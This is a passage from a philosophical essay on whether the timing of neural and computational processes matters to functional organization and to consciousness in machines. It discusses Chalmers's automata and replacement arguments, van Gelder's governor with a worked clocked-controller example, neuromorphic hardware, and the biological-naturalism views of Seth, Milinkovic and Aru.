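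Chalmers's *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (2012) gives the idea a mathematical form, the combinatorial-state automaton. Its overall state is a list of substates, S₁ to Sₙ, and each has its own rule:

next Sᵢ = fᵢ(S₁, ..., Sₙ, inputs)

A physical system implements the automaton if its parts correspond to the items on the list and each overall state reliably causes the one that the rules require. This must hold for every state the system could be in, including those that never occur, so a wall doesn't qualify just because someone can label its successive states to fit. The next state may come after any length of time. For example, the two units that copy each other, from the section on update schedules, form an automaton with the rules "next A = B" and "next B = A". Two circuits that swap values every nanosecond implement it, and so do two pen friends who swap them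 by post.

A Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, has a head that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Chalmers turns it into a combinatorial-state automaton by listing the state of the head and, for each square of the tape, its symbol and whether the head is there. He remarks that writing a symbol and moving the head could count as one transition or two, and that little depends on the choice. The choice would matter a good deal if every transition took a fixed time.

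Miłkowski (2011), in *Beyond Formal Structure*, points out that the Turing machine formalism does not specify how much real time a step takes. Counting steps is not much help in describing a computation's timing either. Brown (2012), in *Combinatorial-state automata and models of computation*, argues that a combinatorial-state automaton can perform any computation in a single step. Its rules can be as complicated as we like, so one step could take it from a chess position to the best move.

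### Three readings and two test cases

We can read "the same functional organization" in three ways:

- *Order reading*: the same states follow each other in the same order.
- *Relative reading*: the ratios between the intervals also match.
- *Absolute reading*: the intervals match in seconds.

Two imaginary cases separate them. In the late-neuron case, surgeons replace one neuron with a chip that always gives the right response, but 50 milliseconds late. In the slowed-world case, everything in a brain and its surroundings takes ten times as long, including falling balls and the clocks on the wall. A more realistic version of the second case is a computer that simulates a person in a room and runs at a tenth of its usual clock rate.

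| Reading | One neuron answers 50 ms late | Brain and surroundings slow down tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Same organization only if everything else waits | Same organization |
| Relative | Different organization | Same organization |
| Absolute | Different organization | Different organization |

The late neuron is a complicated case for the order reading because its delay can also change the order of spikes. If the other neurons waited for the chip, as Loihi's cores wait for the slowest core, the brain would go through the same states in the same order. But real neurons do not wait. A cortical neuron can receive about 500 other spikes in 50 milliseconds, so the late spike arrives after hundreds that it should have preceded. If it was supposed to combine with one of those to make the receiving neuron fire, the earlier spike's effect has almost gone by the time the late one arrives. The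 brain then enters states it would not otherwise have entered.

Chalmers does not explicitly choose among these readings, and his remarks support different ones. He calls the abstract pattern of interaction among a system's parts its causal topology, and he includes stretching and expanding the system among the changes that preserve it. But if we made a brain ten times as long without speeding up its signals, two spikes that used to reach a neuron 2 milliseconds apart might arrive 20 milliseconds apart. By then most of the first spike's effect would have faded, and the neuron might no longer fire. Stretching preserves the pattern of interaction only if spikes that used to arrive nearly together still do, and Chalmers presumably meant that kind of stretching.

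In the earlier paper, Chalmers refers to functional "isomorphs", systems with the same organization, that run much faster or slower than the original. This rules out the absolute reading, at least as an account of how he uses the term. He also requires isomorphs to be in corresponding states at the time in question, since otherwise a person's sleeping twin would count as one. A brain and a copy slowed tenfold soon fail this test if we compare them at the same clock time, but they pass if we compare the brain's first second with the copy's first ten seconds.

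### How behaviour brings timing in

Timing becomes relevant again because of how finely Chalmers requires the organization to be described. The description must be fine enough to determine the system's behavioural capacities and dispositions, and he thinks the level of neurons is probably fine enough for a brain.

Many dispositions depend on how long internal processes take. A ball dropped from 1.25 metres lands after about half a second. If two people's brains go through the same states in the same order, but one takes twice as long, the faster person may catch the ball and the slower person miss it. A description of only the order of their brain states would be the same for both people, so it is too coarse by Chalmers's standard. If the description also included the ball, the order of events would differ, because the slower person's hand closes after the ball has passed.

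Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, likewise argues that speed matters to function because a behaviour is partly defined by its timing. The role of many mental states also depends on response speed and on the right temporal coupling to other processes or the environment.

Under this condition, timing is part of the organization only where behaviour depends on it, and only to the precision that behaviour requires. If a chip in the pathway that compares when a sound reaches each ear answered 50 milliseconds late, it would ruin the comparison, because the delay is about 80 times the range of useful time differences. A neuron that helped to adjust appetite over several hours could probably be just as late without affecting the person's behaviour.

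This argument supports the relative reading if the ratios include those between the brain's processes and the world's, but it does not support the absolute reading. In the slowed world, the ball takes ten times as long to fall and the hand takes ten times as long to close, so the person still catches it. Brains have to meet deadlines measured in seconds only because the world around them runs at a fixed speed.

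It also creates a difficulty for Chalmers's idea of slower isomorphs. A brain running a thousand times slower than the original could not catch a ball or hold a conversation in the ordinary world. It would lack many of the original's dispositions, so it would not be an isomorph unless its surroundings slowed down too.

Miłkowski includes timing for a different reason. Psychologists use reaction times to find out how people carry out a task. In studies of mental rotation, people take longer to compare two drawings of an object when one is rotated further from the other. An abstract model of computation cannot predict these times without information about the speed of the machinery. Miłkowski therefore wants an account of implementation to cover the whole causal mechanism, including its dynamics.

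Reaction times are evidence about mental processes, but that doesn't mean they are part of the mind's functional organization. An engineer could use a program's running times to work out what it does, even though the same program can run on two processors at different clock rates.

### Writing a delay as extra states

An order-only formalism can represent relative timing if it has enough states. Suppose each step of an automaton stands for 1 millisecond, and spikes from neuron A take 3 milliseconds to reach neuron B. We can add three components that pass the spike along:

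next D₁ = A

next D₂ = D₁

next D₃ = D₂

next B = f(D₃, other inputs)

The spike reaches D₃ three steps after A fires, and B responds to it at the following update. A delay of 50 milliseconds needs 50 such components if each step represents 1 millisecond, or 5,000 if each step represents 10 microseconds.

The extra components can correspond to real parts of a brain. If a nerve fibre carries spikes at 1 metre per second, a spike moves 1 millimetre per step, so D₁, D₂ and D₃ can stand for successive millimetres of the fibre.

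The leaky neuron's time constant also becomes part of a rule. With a 1-millisecond step and a 10-millisecond time constant, an undisturbed neuron keeps about 90 percent of its voltage above rest at each step. Doubling both durations leaves that percentage the same, so the rule contains their ratio but neither duration in seconds.

The automaton still does not constrain how long a physical machine takes over each step. On Loihi, whose steps vary in length, two delays of three steps each would be equal in the model but could differ in physical time. To make the ratios between physical delays match those in the model, we would have to require that all steps last equally long. To fix the absolute timing as well, we would only need to add the length of a step in seconds.

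Someone who accepts the relative reading therefore has to decide whether to count intervals in steps or measure them in physical time. Under Chalmers's condition about behaviour, counting steps seems to be enough when the machine simulates both the person and the surroundings, because uneven steps then don't change what the simulated person does. If the machine controls a robot in the ordinary world, uneven steps could make the robot drop the ball.

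A combinatorial-state automaton also updates all its components together, whereas neurons change at different moments. Logos con carne's *Failed States (part 1)* (2019) considers two ways to fit such neurons into the format. The first, used above, records the overall state at every tick of a fast clock. The second starts a new overall state whenever any neuron changes and attaches a code for the time. With time codes, a duration becomes a stored value, much like the offsets that Morrison and colleagues' program attaches to spikes, and a machine can store the value "3 milliseconds" without any of its operations taking that long.

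Chalmers mentions a third possibility, replacing the steps with differential equations for quantities that change in continuous time. He thinks whether to call the result computation is mostly a matter of terminology. These equations contain time constants, so they could specify durations in seconds. But we can also divide every time in them by one of the constants, which leaves only ratios. Moving to continuous time therefore does not settle the choice between the relative and absolute readings. Chalmers thinks discrete steps can still capture everything important about cognition, because noise in the brain obscures the finest detail.

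### Replacing neurons with clocked chips

Chalmers supports organizational invariance with two thought experiments, and both require the replacement parts to keep good time.

In the fading qualia argument ("qualia" are the felt qualities of experience), Chalmers first assumes that the principle is false, so that a silicon isomorph of a conscious person could lack experience. In the thought experiment, surgeons turn the person into the isomorph by replacing one neuron at a time. Experience must then either vanish with the replacement of a single neuron or fade gradually. Chalmers finds a sudden disappearance implausible because the laws of nature show no such jumps elsewhere. If experience fades, someone halfway through sees a pale pink but sincerely describes a bright red. This person is rational and attentive yet wrong about nearly everything in their own experience. Chalmers thinks this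 is very unlikely, and concludes that the isomorph is conscious.

The dancing qualia argument is meant to show that the isomorph's experiences are also of the same kind. If the person sees red where the isomorph sees blue, then somewhere in the series two systems differ in no more than a tenth of their parts but have noticeably different experiences. The surgeons give one of them a silicon copy of the neural circuit that differs, and a switch that sets which circuit is in use. Each flip changes the person's experience from red to blue or back, but the organization stays the same, so the person never shows any sign of noticing.

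Now suppose the chips are clocked, with each one reading its inputs once per time step. They need not respond late, because a neuron often takes several milliseconds to respond. A chip that calculates its response in microseconds can delay it to match.

Both arguments assume that the rest of the brain responds to the chips as it would to neurons. This does not require perfect timing. The spike times of cortical neurons already vary by up to about a millisecond, so a random error of a tenth of that would add little to the total variation. Hearing relies on more precise timing, but a clocked chip can match that too. However, the chips must not all round their spikes to one coarse time grid, or they would fire together when neurons would not.

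When the silicon circuit takes over in the dancing qualia argument, it has to be in the same state as the neural one. Chalmers suggests keeping both circuits connected to their inputs so that their states match. This may not work if the circuit is chaotic, because tiny timing differences would soon put the two in different states. Flipping the switch might then change the person's experience for ordinary functional reasons, and the person might well notice.

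A spare circuit of living neurons would have the same problem because of noise, which suggests repairing the argument by comparing a switch to chips with a switch to spare neurons. If only the switch to chips changed the person's experience from red to blue, the person would undergo a dramatic change but be no more likely to report it than after a switch to spare neurons, which is about as hard to believe as the original story.

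Neither argument shows whether absolute timing matters. Chalmers acknowledges that a circuit from a much faster or slower isomorph would not work in the original brain. He proposes speeding up or slowing down one of the systems until they match, but the change of speed might itself alter experience. He thinks it would be arbitrary if speed could do this when nothing else could. The neurons in BrainScaleS-2, for example, run about a thousand times faster than those in a living brain, so the thought experiment could use them only in a brain sped up by the same factor.

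Other objections to the two arguments do not depend on timing. Mogensen's objection, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, rests partly on the assumption that consciousness is associated with vagueness. *Let's dance! The equivocation in Chalmers' dancing qualia argument* (1998) argues that the dancing argument has a gap that cannot be closed. The philosopher Ned Block thinks that such arguments beg the question, because someone who believes the material matters will deny that unchanged behaviour shows unchanged experience.

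### The objection from small differences

Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, objects that the replacement arguments assume a perfect functional duplicate of a brain in another material, and that no such duplicate exists. One of his main examples is timing. A process in the duplicate might take a millisecond longer, or two parallel processes might be slightly less synchronized. He thinks it makes no sense to ask how much fidelity a "perfect" duplicate needs, because functional similarity comes in degrees. Each replacement changes the system a little, inside and out, and the changes add up, so he argues that we have no reason to believe that experience stays the same.

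When Godfrey-Smith gave the talk, Chalmers replied that biological systems are noisy. A neuron's response to an input falls within a range, and a replacement chip only has to respond within the same range. The original neuron might have done exactly what the chip did if the noise had been different.

Godfrey-Smith answers that this covers only a single operation. Neurons change as they work and do not respond the same way twice to the same stimulus, so small differences can compound. He also counts the noise as a functional feature of living systems that a duplicate may lack.

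Chalmers's reply needs strengthening to meet this point. A chip has to reproduce how a neuron changes with use as well as how it responds now. Cao suggests counting changes in a unit's own state as part of its output because they affect its later responses. The chip's errors also must not all be in the same direction. If learning depends on which of two neurons fires first, a chip that is always half a millisecond late could gradually cause neighbouring neurons to learn differently, even if each response looks normal.

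But small differences also compound in an ordinary brain. If the chips reproduce the whole range of histories the brain might have had, with about the right probabilities, compounding is no more of a problem for them than for the brain.

The objection also weakens the fading argument less than it seems to. Suppose each replacement alters experience slightly, as Godfrey-Smith thinks an extra millisecond would. For experience to disappear, these changes would have to add up to a total loss while the person still described a bright red, and small timing errors make that no easier to believe. Chalmers does need the extra assumption that a small change in function brings at most a small change in experience, and someone who already thinks the material matters has no reason to grant it.

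Whether a timing error counts as small depends on which brain processes matter. Godfrey-Smith thinks experience depends partly on large-scale rhythms. He describes experiments in which the timing of activity in a fly's brain, at 20 to 30 cycles per second, became linked to the flicker of the object the fly was attending to. At 25 cycles per second, each cycle lasts 40 milliseconds, so a 1-millisecond error is a fortieth of a cycle. The late neuron in the test case would be off by more than a full cycle.

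Cao's own argument does not dispute organizational invariance. She doubts that anything except a brain could have a brain's organization, because so many of the brain's chemical and metabolic processes play functional roles. Simulating two proteins interacting for even less than a millisecond takes an enormous amount of computing. If such details affect behaviour, a chip might be unable to calculate them in time. Mogensen notes that organizational invariance could be true even if the laws of nature allowed no conscious systems without neurons and similar cells. In that case, no silicon system would meet the principle's conditions.

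The strength of this argument depends on how much chemical detail a chip would have to calculate. A chip does not need to simulate every protein if a simpler rule predicts the neuron's responses and lasting changes to within the neuron's own noise. Nobody knows how simple such a rule could be for a whole brain.

### When correct timing is part of the task

Ritchie and Klein base their defense of the role of timing on real-time computing rather than consciousness. They argue that in real-time computing, correct timing helps to define the task. An adding machine succeeds if it produces the right sum, but the Atari's *Pac-Man* program succeeded only if it produced the right data at the right moment.

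Engineers distinguish three kinds of deadline. Missing a hard deadline makes the whole system fail. A result that misses a firm deadline is useless, but the system can tolerate an occasional miss. After a soft deadline, the result gradually loses value. Human behaviour seems to involve all three. A blink that comes after grit has entered the eye misses a firm deadline, and a slow reply in conversation misses a soft one.

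Ritchie and Klein reject the idea that timing is just another engineering constraint, like cost or beauty. They argue that an ugly, expensive adding machine still adds correctly, whereas a real-time system that misses its deadlines does its job wrongly.

Another objection is that we can turn "compute A" into "compute A and deliver it at time T", which is again an abstract problem. Ritchie and Klein reply that stating when a result is due does not explain how a machine reliably delivers it then. The reply is correct, and it also applies to the chain of delay components, which specifies how many steps a spike takes but doesn't keep a physical machine on schedule. But the reply is about explaining why a machine succeeds. Applying it to minds also requires the claim that the brain is a computing system with such deadlines, which Ritchie and Klein suggest cognitive scientists could adopt.

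Although they write about absolute time, their example fits the relative reading. If the television, the console and the player all ran ten times slower, the maze would still appear correctly. The program had to meet a deadline in microseconds because the television standard fixed the speed of the beam.

They conclude that real-time computing is not medium-independent, meaning that one cannot describe the task without some reference to the hardware. Many kinds of hardware can still perform the task, just as parts made of different materials can lift the valves in an engine if they have the right shape and strength. Their main example is an ordinary clocked processor.

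Campero and colleagues use this view in their classification of objections to consciousness in digital machines. They sort the objections into three levels: what a system computes, how it computes it, and what physically carries out the computation. They also grade each objection by strength. Degree 1 objections challenge computational functionalism without directly ruling out digital consciousness. Degree 2 objections identify serious practical obstacles to digital consciousness, and degree 3 objections, if correct, show that it is impossible.

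They place physical time at the level of how a system computes, with degree 1. Requiring particular timing conflicts with computational functionalism as strictly stated, because standard models identify a computation by its steps, regardless of how long they take. A program paused for a thousand years and then resumed would still count as the same computation. But a theorist can keep the spirit of the view by including timing in the definition of a computation, and a digital machine can then meet the requirement by running at the right speed. They assign degree 3 to the claim that consciousness needs analog processing.

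Degree 1 seems right if digital hardware can achieve the required precision, as it can for spike timing. If Cao is right that a machine would also have to reproduce a great deal of chemistry at the right speed, the objection becomes a practical obstacle and belongs in degree 2.

Campero and colleagues also compare a computer running an algorithm with a description of the same algorithm laid out across a wall. Both preserve the order of the states, but they seem to be importantly different processes. This is weaker evidence for including durations than it first appears, because the states on the wall do not cause one another. The wall therefore fails Chalmers's conditions for implementing a computation even if functional organization includes only the order of states.

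### Which reading favours event-driven hardware

None of the three readings favours event-driven hardware as such. The order reading allows any machine that goes through the right states in the right order, whether it is an ordinary processor, TrueNorth or Loihi.

The relative reading allows the same machines if we count intervals in steps, but if we measure them in physical time, a steady clock becomes an advantage. Loihi's intervals stretch during busy periods unless something outside the network holds every step to a fixed length. The analog neurons of DYNAP-SE avoid this problem, but their time constants differ slightly from circuit to circuit. Mayr and colleagues' clocked switched-capacitor chip keeps its intervals in proportion.

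The absolute reading requires a system to run at the speed of a brain. SpiNNaker's clocked processors can do this, if millisecond updates are precise enough. BrainScaleS-2 runs far too fast, even though its voltages change continuously.

Event-driven computation has a practical advantage when timing must be very precise. A program that updates a neuron every 10 microseconds performs 100,000 updates per second, whether or not anything happens. If the neuron receives 10,000 spikes per second, a program that updates it only when a spike arrives does a tenth of the work. Clocked hardware can save this work too, as SENECA's cores do.

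## Whether minds need real-time coupling to a body and a world

In the 1990s the philosopher Tim van Gelder argued that cognition unfolds in real time, and that computation, which consists of steps in a certain order, is the wrong model for it. His argument opposes treating the deadline for catching a ball as external to the mind, like the time limit on an exam, which does not change what counts as a right answer. His main example was the centrifugal governor, a device that regulates the speed of a steam engine.

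### Watt's governor

A steam engine speeds up when its load falls or the steam pressure rises. The governor that James Watt adapted for his engines in 1788 keeps the speed nearly constant. The engine turns a spindle with two hinged arms, each with a heavy ball at the end. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. The engine then slows, the balls drop, and the valve opens again.

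If θ is the angle between the arms and the spindle, it obeys the equation

d²θ/dt² = (nω)² · cos θ · sin θ − (g/l) · sin θ − r · dθ/dt

Here ω is the engine's speed, n is the gear ratio between engine and spindle, g is the acceleration due to gravity, l is the length of the arms and r is the friction at the hinges. The first term is the spin throwing the arms outwards, the second is gravity pulling them down, and the third is friction damping their motion. At a steady speed the arms settle where the first two terms cancel. Arms half a metre long settle at about 28 degrees if the spindle turns 45 times a minute, and at about 54 degrees if it turns 55 times.

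The arm angle sets the valve, the valve affects the engine's speed, and the speed affects the arm angle. At every moment, the arm angle and the engine's speed each influence how fast the other is changing. Van Gelder called this relationship coupling.

He contrasted Watt's device with an imaginary computational governor, which does the same job by repeating a routine:

1. Measure the speed of the flywheel.
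2. Compare it with the desired speed.
3. If they match, return to step 1. Otherwise, measure the steam pressure and calculate how much it should change and how far to move the valve.
4. Move the valve and return to step 1.

The routine specifies the order of the steps but not how long they take. Its designer only has to make sure the machine finishes soon enough. Watt's governor has no such steps, and the rate at which its arms move is part of how it works.

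Van Gelder thought cognition was more like Watt's governor than a digital computer. For example, a person's preferences can shift during deliberation, so the choice may depend on when the person stops. A theory that lists only the steps leading to a decision does not predict this.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth retells the example in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, writing that a computational governor would be hopelessly inefficient and would reflect a misunderstanding of what is going on. That would have been true in 1788, but clocked electronic governors now regulate many engines and turbines. Van Gelder claimed that a non-computational governor is a better model of the brain, not that a computational one couldn't work. His claim could be true even if a clocked machine can do everything the brain does.

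### Replies to van Gelder

Van Gelder set out his general view in *The Dynamical Hypothesis in Cognitive Science* (1998), which appeared with replies from other researchers. Much of the debate was about representation. Van Gelder had said that the governor works without representing anything. The philosopher William Bechtel answered that the arm angle represents the engine's speed, because it varies with the speed and is used to control the valve for that reason. Bechtel seems to be right, but this doesn't affect the argument about time, because a system can contain representations and still depend on how long its processes take.

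Another objection was that the hypothesis excludes nothing. A digital computer also changes state over time according to rules, so it too is a dynamical system in the mathematical sense. Van Gelder answered by reserving the term for quantitative systems, in which the distances between states and between times can be measured and affect the system's behaviour. This requirement is closer to duration dependence than to continuous change. A model neuron that advances in millisecond steps seems to satisfy it, provided the machine keeps each step in time with a real millisecond.

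Critics also doubted that the governor is typical of cognition. It is always in contact with the engine it regulates, whereas a person planning next year's holiday has to think about places and events that are not present. Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio had argued in 1994 that such tasks are the most likely to need internal representations. A delay of a second also hardly matters in these tasks. Van Gelder's view is therefore most plausible for activities such as catching, walking and conversation.

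### A controller with a clock

A simple example shows how much of the governor's coupling survives when a clocked machine does the controlling. Let x be how far something is from its target, such as the tilt of a pole that someone is trying to balance. Suppose that x grows at a rate equal to its own size, and that a controller can add a push u:

dx/dt = x + u

Without a push, the error x is multiplied by about 2.7 every second. A controller that continuously applies a push of u = −3x changes the equation to dx/dt = −2x, and after one second 13.5 percent of the error remains.

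A clocked controller reads x once every T seconds and holds its push constant until the next reading. If the last reading was x₀, then u stays at −3x₀, and t seconds later

x(t) = x₀ · (3 − 2eᵗ)

Each full interval therefore multiplies the error by 3 − 2eᵀ. The error shrinks if this number is between −1 and 1, which requires eᵀ to be less than 2. T must therefore be less than ln 2, or about 0.69 seconds.

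| Time between readings | Error multiplied by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 s | 0.980 | Shrinks smoothly |
| 0.1 s | 0.790 | Shrinks smoothly |
| 0.405 s | 0 | Gone after one interval |
| 0.5 s | −0.297 | Shrinks, changing sign each time |
| 0.69 s | About −1 | Swings back and forth without shrinking |
| 0.8 s | −1.451 | Grows until control fails |

With readings every hundredth of a second, 13.1 percent of the error remains after one second, almost the same as with continuous control. The clocked controller isn't always worse. With readings every 0.405 seconds, it in theory removes the whole error in one interval, whereas the continuous controller gets closer to the target but never reaches it.

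A late reading can undo this. Suppose the controller normally reads every 0.5 seconds but misses one reading, so it holds the same push for a full second. The error then becomes 2.4 times as large, in the opposite direction. The controller can still recover if it can push hard enough. Suppose its push is limited to 3 units and the error starts at 1. It can recover from one missed reading over the next few, but if it misses two in a row, the error reaches almost 6 units and even the hardest push cannot bring it back.

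Control through continuous mutual influence can fail too. Some steam engines with governors swung between running too fast and too slow, and in 1868 the physicist James Clerk Maxwell worked out the mathematical conditions under which this instability occurs.

The limit on T depends on how fast the world changes. If x changed ten times as fast, the controller would have to read it ten times as often. The controller's speed therefore matters only relative to the world's, as in the relative reading of functional organization.

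An event-driven controller could take a reading whenever the error had halved since the last one. By the same formula, the error takes 0.22 seconds to halve. Events in the world would then determine when the controller acted, but control would be stable for the same reason as before: each reading would come before the 0.69-second limit.

SpiNNaker updates every millisecond, nearly 700 times as often as this example requires, and TrueNorth usually updates at the same rate. Loihi would also be fast enough, but its designers would have to plan for its busiest steps, which are the slowest and may come when the world is changing fastest. BrainScaleS-2 changes state continuously, but the effect of an input on its neurons fades within tens of microseconds, so a neuron that had to respond to a slowly falling pole would need extra circuits to store information about earlier inputs.

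A defender of van Gelder could say that the clocked controller is only intermittently coupled to the world, because nothing that happens between readings affects it until the next one. Watt's governor has no such gaps, but brains also respond to the world with a delay. A change in what a person sees takes about a tenth of a second to affect the movement of a hand. Signals flow through the nervous system throughout that delay, whereas the clocked controller takes in nothing between readings. For keeping a pole upright, though, the delay and the gaps between readings matter only if they are long compared with the time the pole takes to fall.

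### Machines in a loop with living neurons

Neurons can themselves be the world to which a machine must keep up. Since the early 1990s physiologists have used a method called dynamic clamp to give a living neuron artificial ion channels, the pores through which current crosses its membrane. An electrode measures the neuron's voltage V, a computer calculates the current that the missing channels would carry, and the electrode injects it:

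I = g · (E − V)

Here g is the conductance of the artificial channels and E is the voltage they pull the neuron towards. The computer repeats this thousands of times per second. The real neuron responds much as if it had the extra channels, although their current changes in steps.

The loop has the same kind of deadline as the pole. If we ignore the neuron's other channels, each update multiplies the difference between V and E by 1 − gT/C, where C is the membrane's capacitance. If C/g is 0.1 milliseconds, updating every 0.05 milliseconds halves the difference each time. If the updates are more than 0.2 milliseconds apart, the voltage overshoots E by more each time. An ordinary clocked computer can replace part of a neuron's membrane, but only if it updates fast enough.

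Kagan and colleagues (2022) grew human or mouse cortical neurons on an array of electrodes and connected the cultures to a simplified version of the video game *Pong*. A computer stimulated each culture at places that depended on the ball's position, and moved the paddle according to the neurons' activity. It gave predictable stimulation after a hit and unpredictable stimulation after a miss. Cultures that received this feedback got better at keeping the ball in play, while those without it did not. The coupling affected what the neurons did, even though the computer ran on a clock. Kagan and colleagues described the cultures as sentient, but Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), cites their work as an example of using "sentient" to mean merely responsive, without implying experience.

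Some loops don't need such speed. In 2020 researchers connected a living rat neuron in Padua to silicon neurons in Zurich over the internet, through artificial synapses in Southampton. Internet delays vary too much to preserve fine spike timing, so such a link is useful only for processes that tolerate the variation.

Muzy ranks computer models of a brain by how closely they interact with the real one. The simplest run on their own. More advanced ones take in measurements of the brain as they run, and the most advanced also stimulate it, so that brain and model affect each other. Muzy thinks clocked machines that process data in large batches are poorly suited to this last kind, and that neuromorphic hardware is a natural choice. But the defining requirement is that the system meet physical constraints, such as a limit on delay, whatever hardware it uses.

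These loops show that neurons can work with clocked hardware, but not whether a mind needs to be in such a loop. A dreaming person has vivid experiences while the eyes are closed and most muscles cannot move, so experience does not require moment-by-moment interaction with the outside world, though it may require such interaction earlier in life. A dreaming brain also remains coupled to the body, whose breathing and circulation it regulates. Seth thinks a body and an environment are probably important for consciousness, but allows that brain tissue grown in a dish might be conscious without them.

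### Seth's argument from life

Seth's view is a form of biological naturalism, which he defines as the claim that only living systems can be conscious, though perhaps not all of them are. In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, Seth notes that an algorithm fixes only the sequence of its states, so a million years could pass between one state and the next. Living systems can't pause like this, because under the second law of thermodynamics they decay into disorder unless they keep using energy to maintain themselves. Seth concludes that brain activity is anchored in continuous time in a way that algorithms are not.

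We can set out the argument in five steps:

1. An algorithm specifies the order of its states but not their durations.
2. A living system has to counteract decay in time, or it dies.
3. So an algorithm alone cannot specify what keeps a living system alive.
4. Consciousness depends on the processes that keep a system alive.
5. So running the right algorithm is not enough for consciousness.

The first three steps are convincing, but they count against algorithms in the abstract, not against clocked machines. An algorithm alone also does not specify what keeps an aircraft in the air, because it leaves out how quickly the control surfaces must move. Clocked autopilots work because the machine running the algorithm takes a definite amount of time over each step.

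Resisting decay does not require continuous change either. A neuron maintains its resting voltage partly with molecular pumps. The cell has to keep pumping continually, but each pump works in cycles, moving three sodium ions out and two potassium ions in each time. Similarly, a clocked computer's main memory usually stores bits as charge on tiny capacitors. The charge leaks, so a circuit has to read and rewrite every bit many times per second or the data disappears. Seth acknowledges that keeping 1s as 1s and 0s as 0s takes energy, and that computers, unlike computations, exist in time.

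The memory circuit also differs from a cell in that it restores the charge in its capacitors but does not rebuild them. Cells continually produce their own parts and the boundary that separates them from their surroundings, a process biologists call autopoiesis. Seth contrasts this with a factory that makes cars but does not make itself. He thinks a robot that had to manage its energy and protect its structure might have a real, non-biological form of self-regulation, but would still not be autopoietic.

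None of the neuromorphic chips compared earlier produces its own parts, and DYNAP-SE's continuously changing voltages bring it no closer to doing so than TrueNorth's ticks. A self-producing machine regulated by a clock would meet the requirement as long as it repaired itself in time. This argument depends on the difference between living and non-living systems, and the difference between continuous and stepwise time adds little to it.

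The argument then depends on its fourth step, that consciousness depends on the processes of life. Seth says he has no conclusive argument for this step. He notes that everything most people agree is conscious is also alive, which is suggestive, but all those systems also have neurons and a history of evolution. His more detailed case starts from predictive processing, the theory that the brain perceives by constantly predicting its sensory signals and correcting the errors. Some of these predictions concern the state of the body and help to regulate it. Seth thinks emotions feel good or bad because they reflect how well this regulation is going. He then traces the same drive to stay alive down to single cells, citing evidence from Chintaluri and Vogels that some neurons' spikes protect them from harmful by-products of their metabolism.

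Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, welcomes Seth's defence of biological naturalism but thinks that extending predictive processing so far beyond perception is probably a mistake.

Seth allows that some machines could be conscious, depending on what consciousness requires. If it is a kind of computation that only some materials can carry out, suitable neuromorphic chips might be conscious. If it depends on non-computational properties such as continuous processes, electric fields or fine-grained timing, a machine would need to have those properties. If it depends on the living material itself, a conscious machine would have to be alive in some sense, though not necessarily made of carbon compounds. Seth leans towards this last possibility. His point about time, taken alone, supports at most the second possibility, and an analog chip such as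 DYNAP-SE already has some of the non-computational properties he lists.

In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, a commentary on Seth, Kleiner observes that some neuromorphic systems, such as the first generation of BrainScaleS, already use continuous-time processes and fine-grained timing. He thinks this creates a dilemma for biological naturalists. If they base their theory on properties like these, they may have to count near-future machines as living. If they instead choose properties that machines still lack, they will have to revise the theory whenever engineers build machines that have them.

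Kleiner suggests defining biological naturalism as the view that no formal description captures what makes a system conscious. He counts any mathematical object as a formal description, including algorithms and differential equations in continuous time. Seth uses continuous time to support biological naturalism, but under Kleiner's definition the view would be false if experience depended on continuous dynamics that someone could write down.

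### Spikes and fields

Milinkovic and Aru place themselves between computational functionalism and biological naturalism. They accept that the brain computes, but think it does so in a way that digital computers don't. In a statement in Neuroscience News' *Consciousness May Require a New Kind of Computation*, they describe three features of this "biological computation". It is hybrid, combining discrete events with continuous processes. It is scale-inseparable, so there is no clean boundary between the algorithm and the material that carries it out. It is metabolically grounded, because the brain's limited energy supply shapes how it works.

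The hybrid feature is the most directly relevant to timing. Continuous changes in voltages, chemical concentrations and electric fields affect when neurons fire, and each spike alters those continuous processes. For example, if an electric field from nearby cells raises a neuron's voltage by 0.2 millivolts while the voltage is climbing towards threshold at 0.1 millivolts per millisecond, the neuron fires about 2 milliseconds early. Its spike slightly changes the field, which shifts when other neurons fire.

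In a talk on their paper, *On Biological and Artificial Consciousness*, Milinkovic gives further examples. Some neurons never spike and instead signal with smoothly varying voltages, which can carry more information per second than spikes while using less energy. A neuron's input branches can produce small local spikes of their own, some of which travel away from the cell body, and this helps the branches detect the order in which inputs arrived. Milinkovic concludes that in a brain "computational time is physical time", and that digital systems can only approximate the continuity of biological systems.

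These examples show that continuous processes matter to how brains work. His evidence about consciousness itself concerns scale integration, a measure of how closely the brain's small-scale and large-scale activity depend on each other. Scale integration was higher in waking people than in people under the anaesthetics propofol and xenon. But it was also lower during REM sleep, when people often dream vividly, so it does not simply track whether someone is having experiences. It also does not test the hybrid feature, since the scales in a clocked simulation could depend closely on each other too.

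*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) includes "clocked" when summarising how Milinkovic and Aru distinguish digital from biological computation. But a clock does not rule out hybrid computation. In both DYNAP-SE and the partly clocked BrainScaleS-2, voltages trigger spikes and spikes change voltages, so both fit the general description of hybrid computation. They lack the shared electric field, because engineers treat unintended influence between neighbouring wires as a fault and design chips to suppress it.

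Silicon chips can be configured so that what they compute is hard to separate from what they are made of. Seth describes experiments in which Adrian Thompson used an evolutionary algorithm to configure ordinary reconfigurable chips. Some of the resulting circuits depended on the positions of components relative to the chip's power supply, and others worked only near a certain room temperature. Such dependence on physical details is close to what Milinkovic and Aru mean by scale-inseparable. They think a conscious machine might be possible with neuromorphic, fluid-based or field-based hardware, but they regard their three features as necessary at best, not sufficient.

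*Biological vs Artificial Consciousness* accepts much of this picture of the brain but doubts that it settles what consciousness needs. The 2025 post suggests that the brain's limited energy supply may be incidental, and that a computer that simulated every aspect of a brain would probably be conscious. Milinkovic and Aru would reply that such a computer only approximates the continuous processes, and the two sides disagree about whether an approximation is enough.

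*Biological computation and the nature of software* (2025) raises a sharper objection, which it credits to the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau. Milinkovic and Aru need a reason to think this is true of consciousness when it isn't true of other things the body does, such as controlling movement. Spikes and continuous processes interact in the motor system too, yet clocked computers control walking robots.

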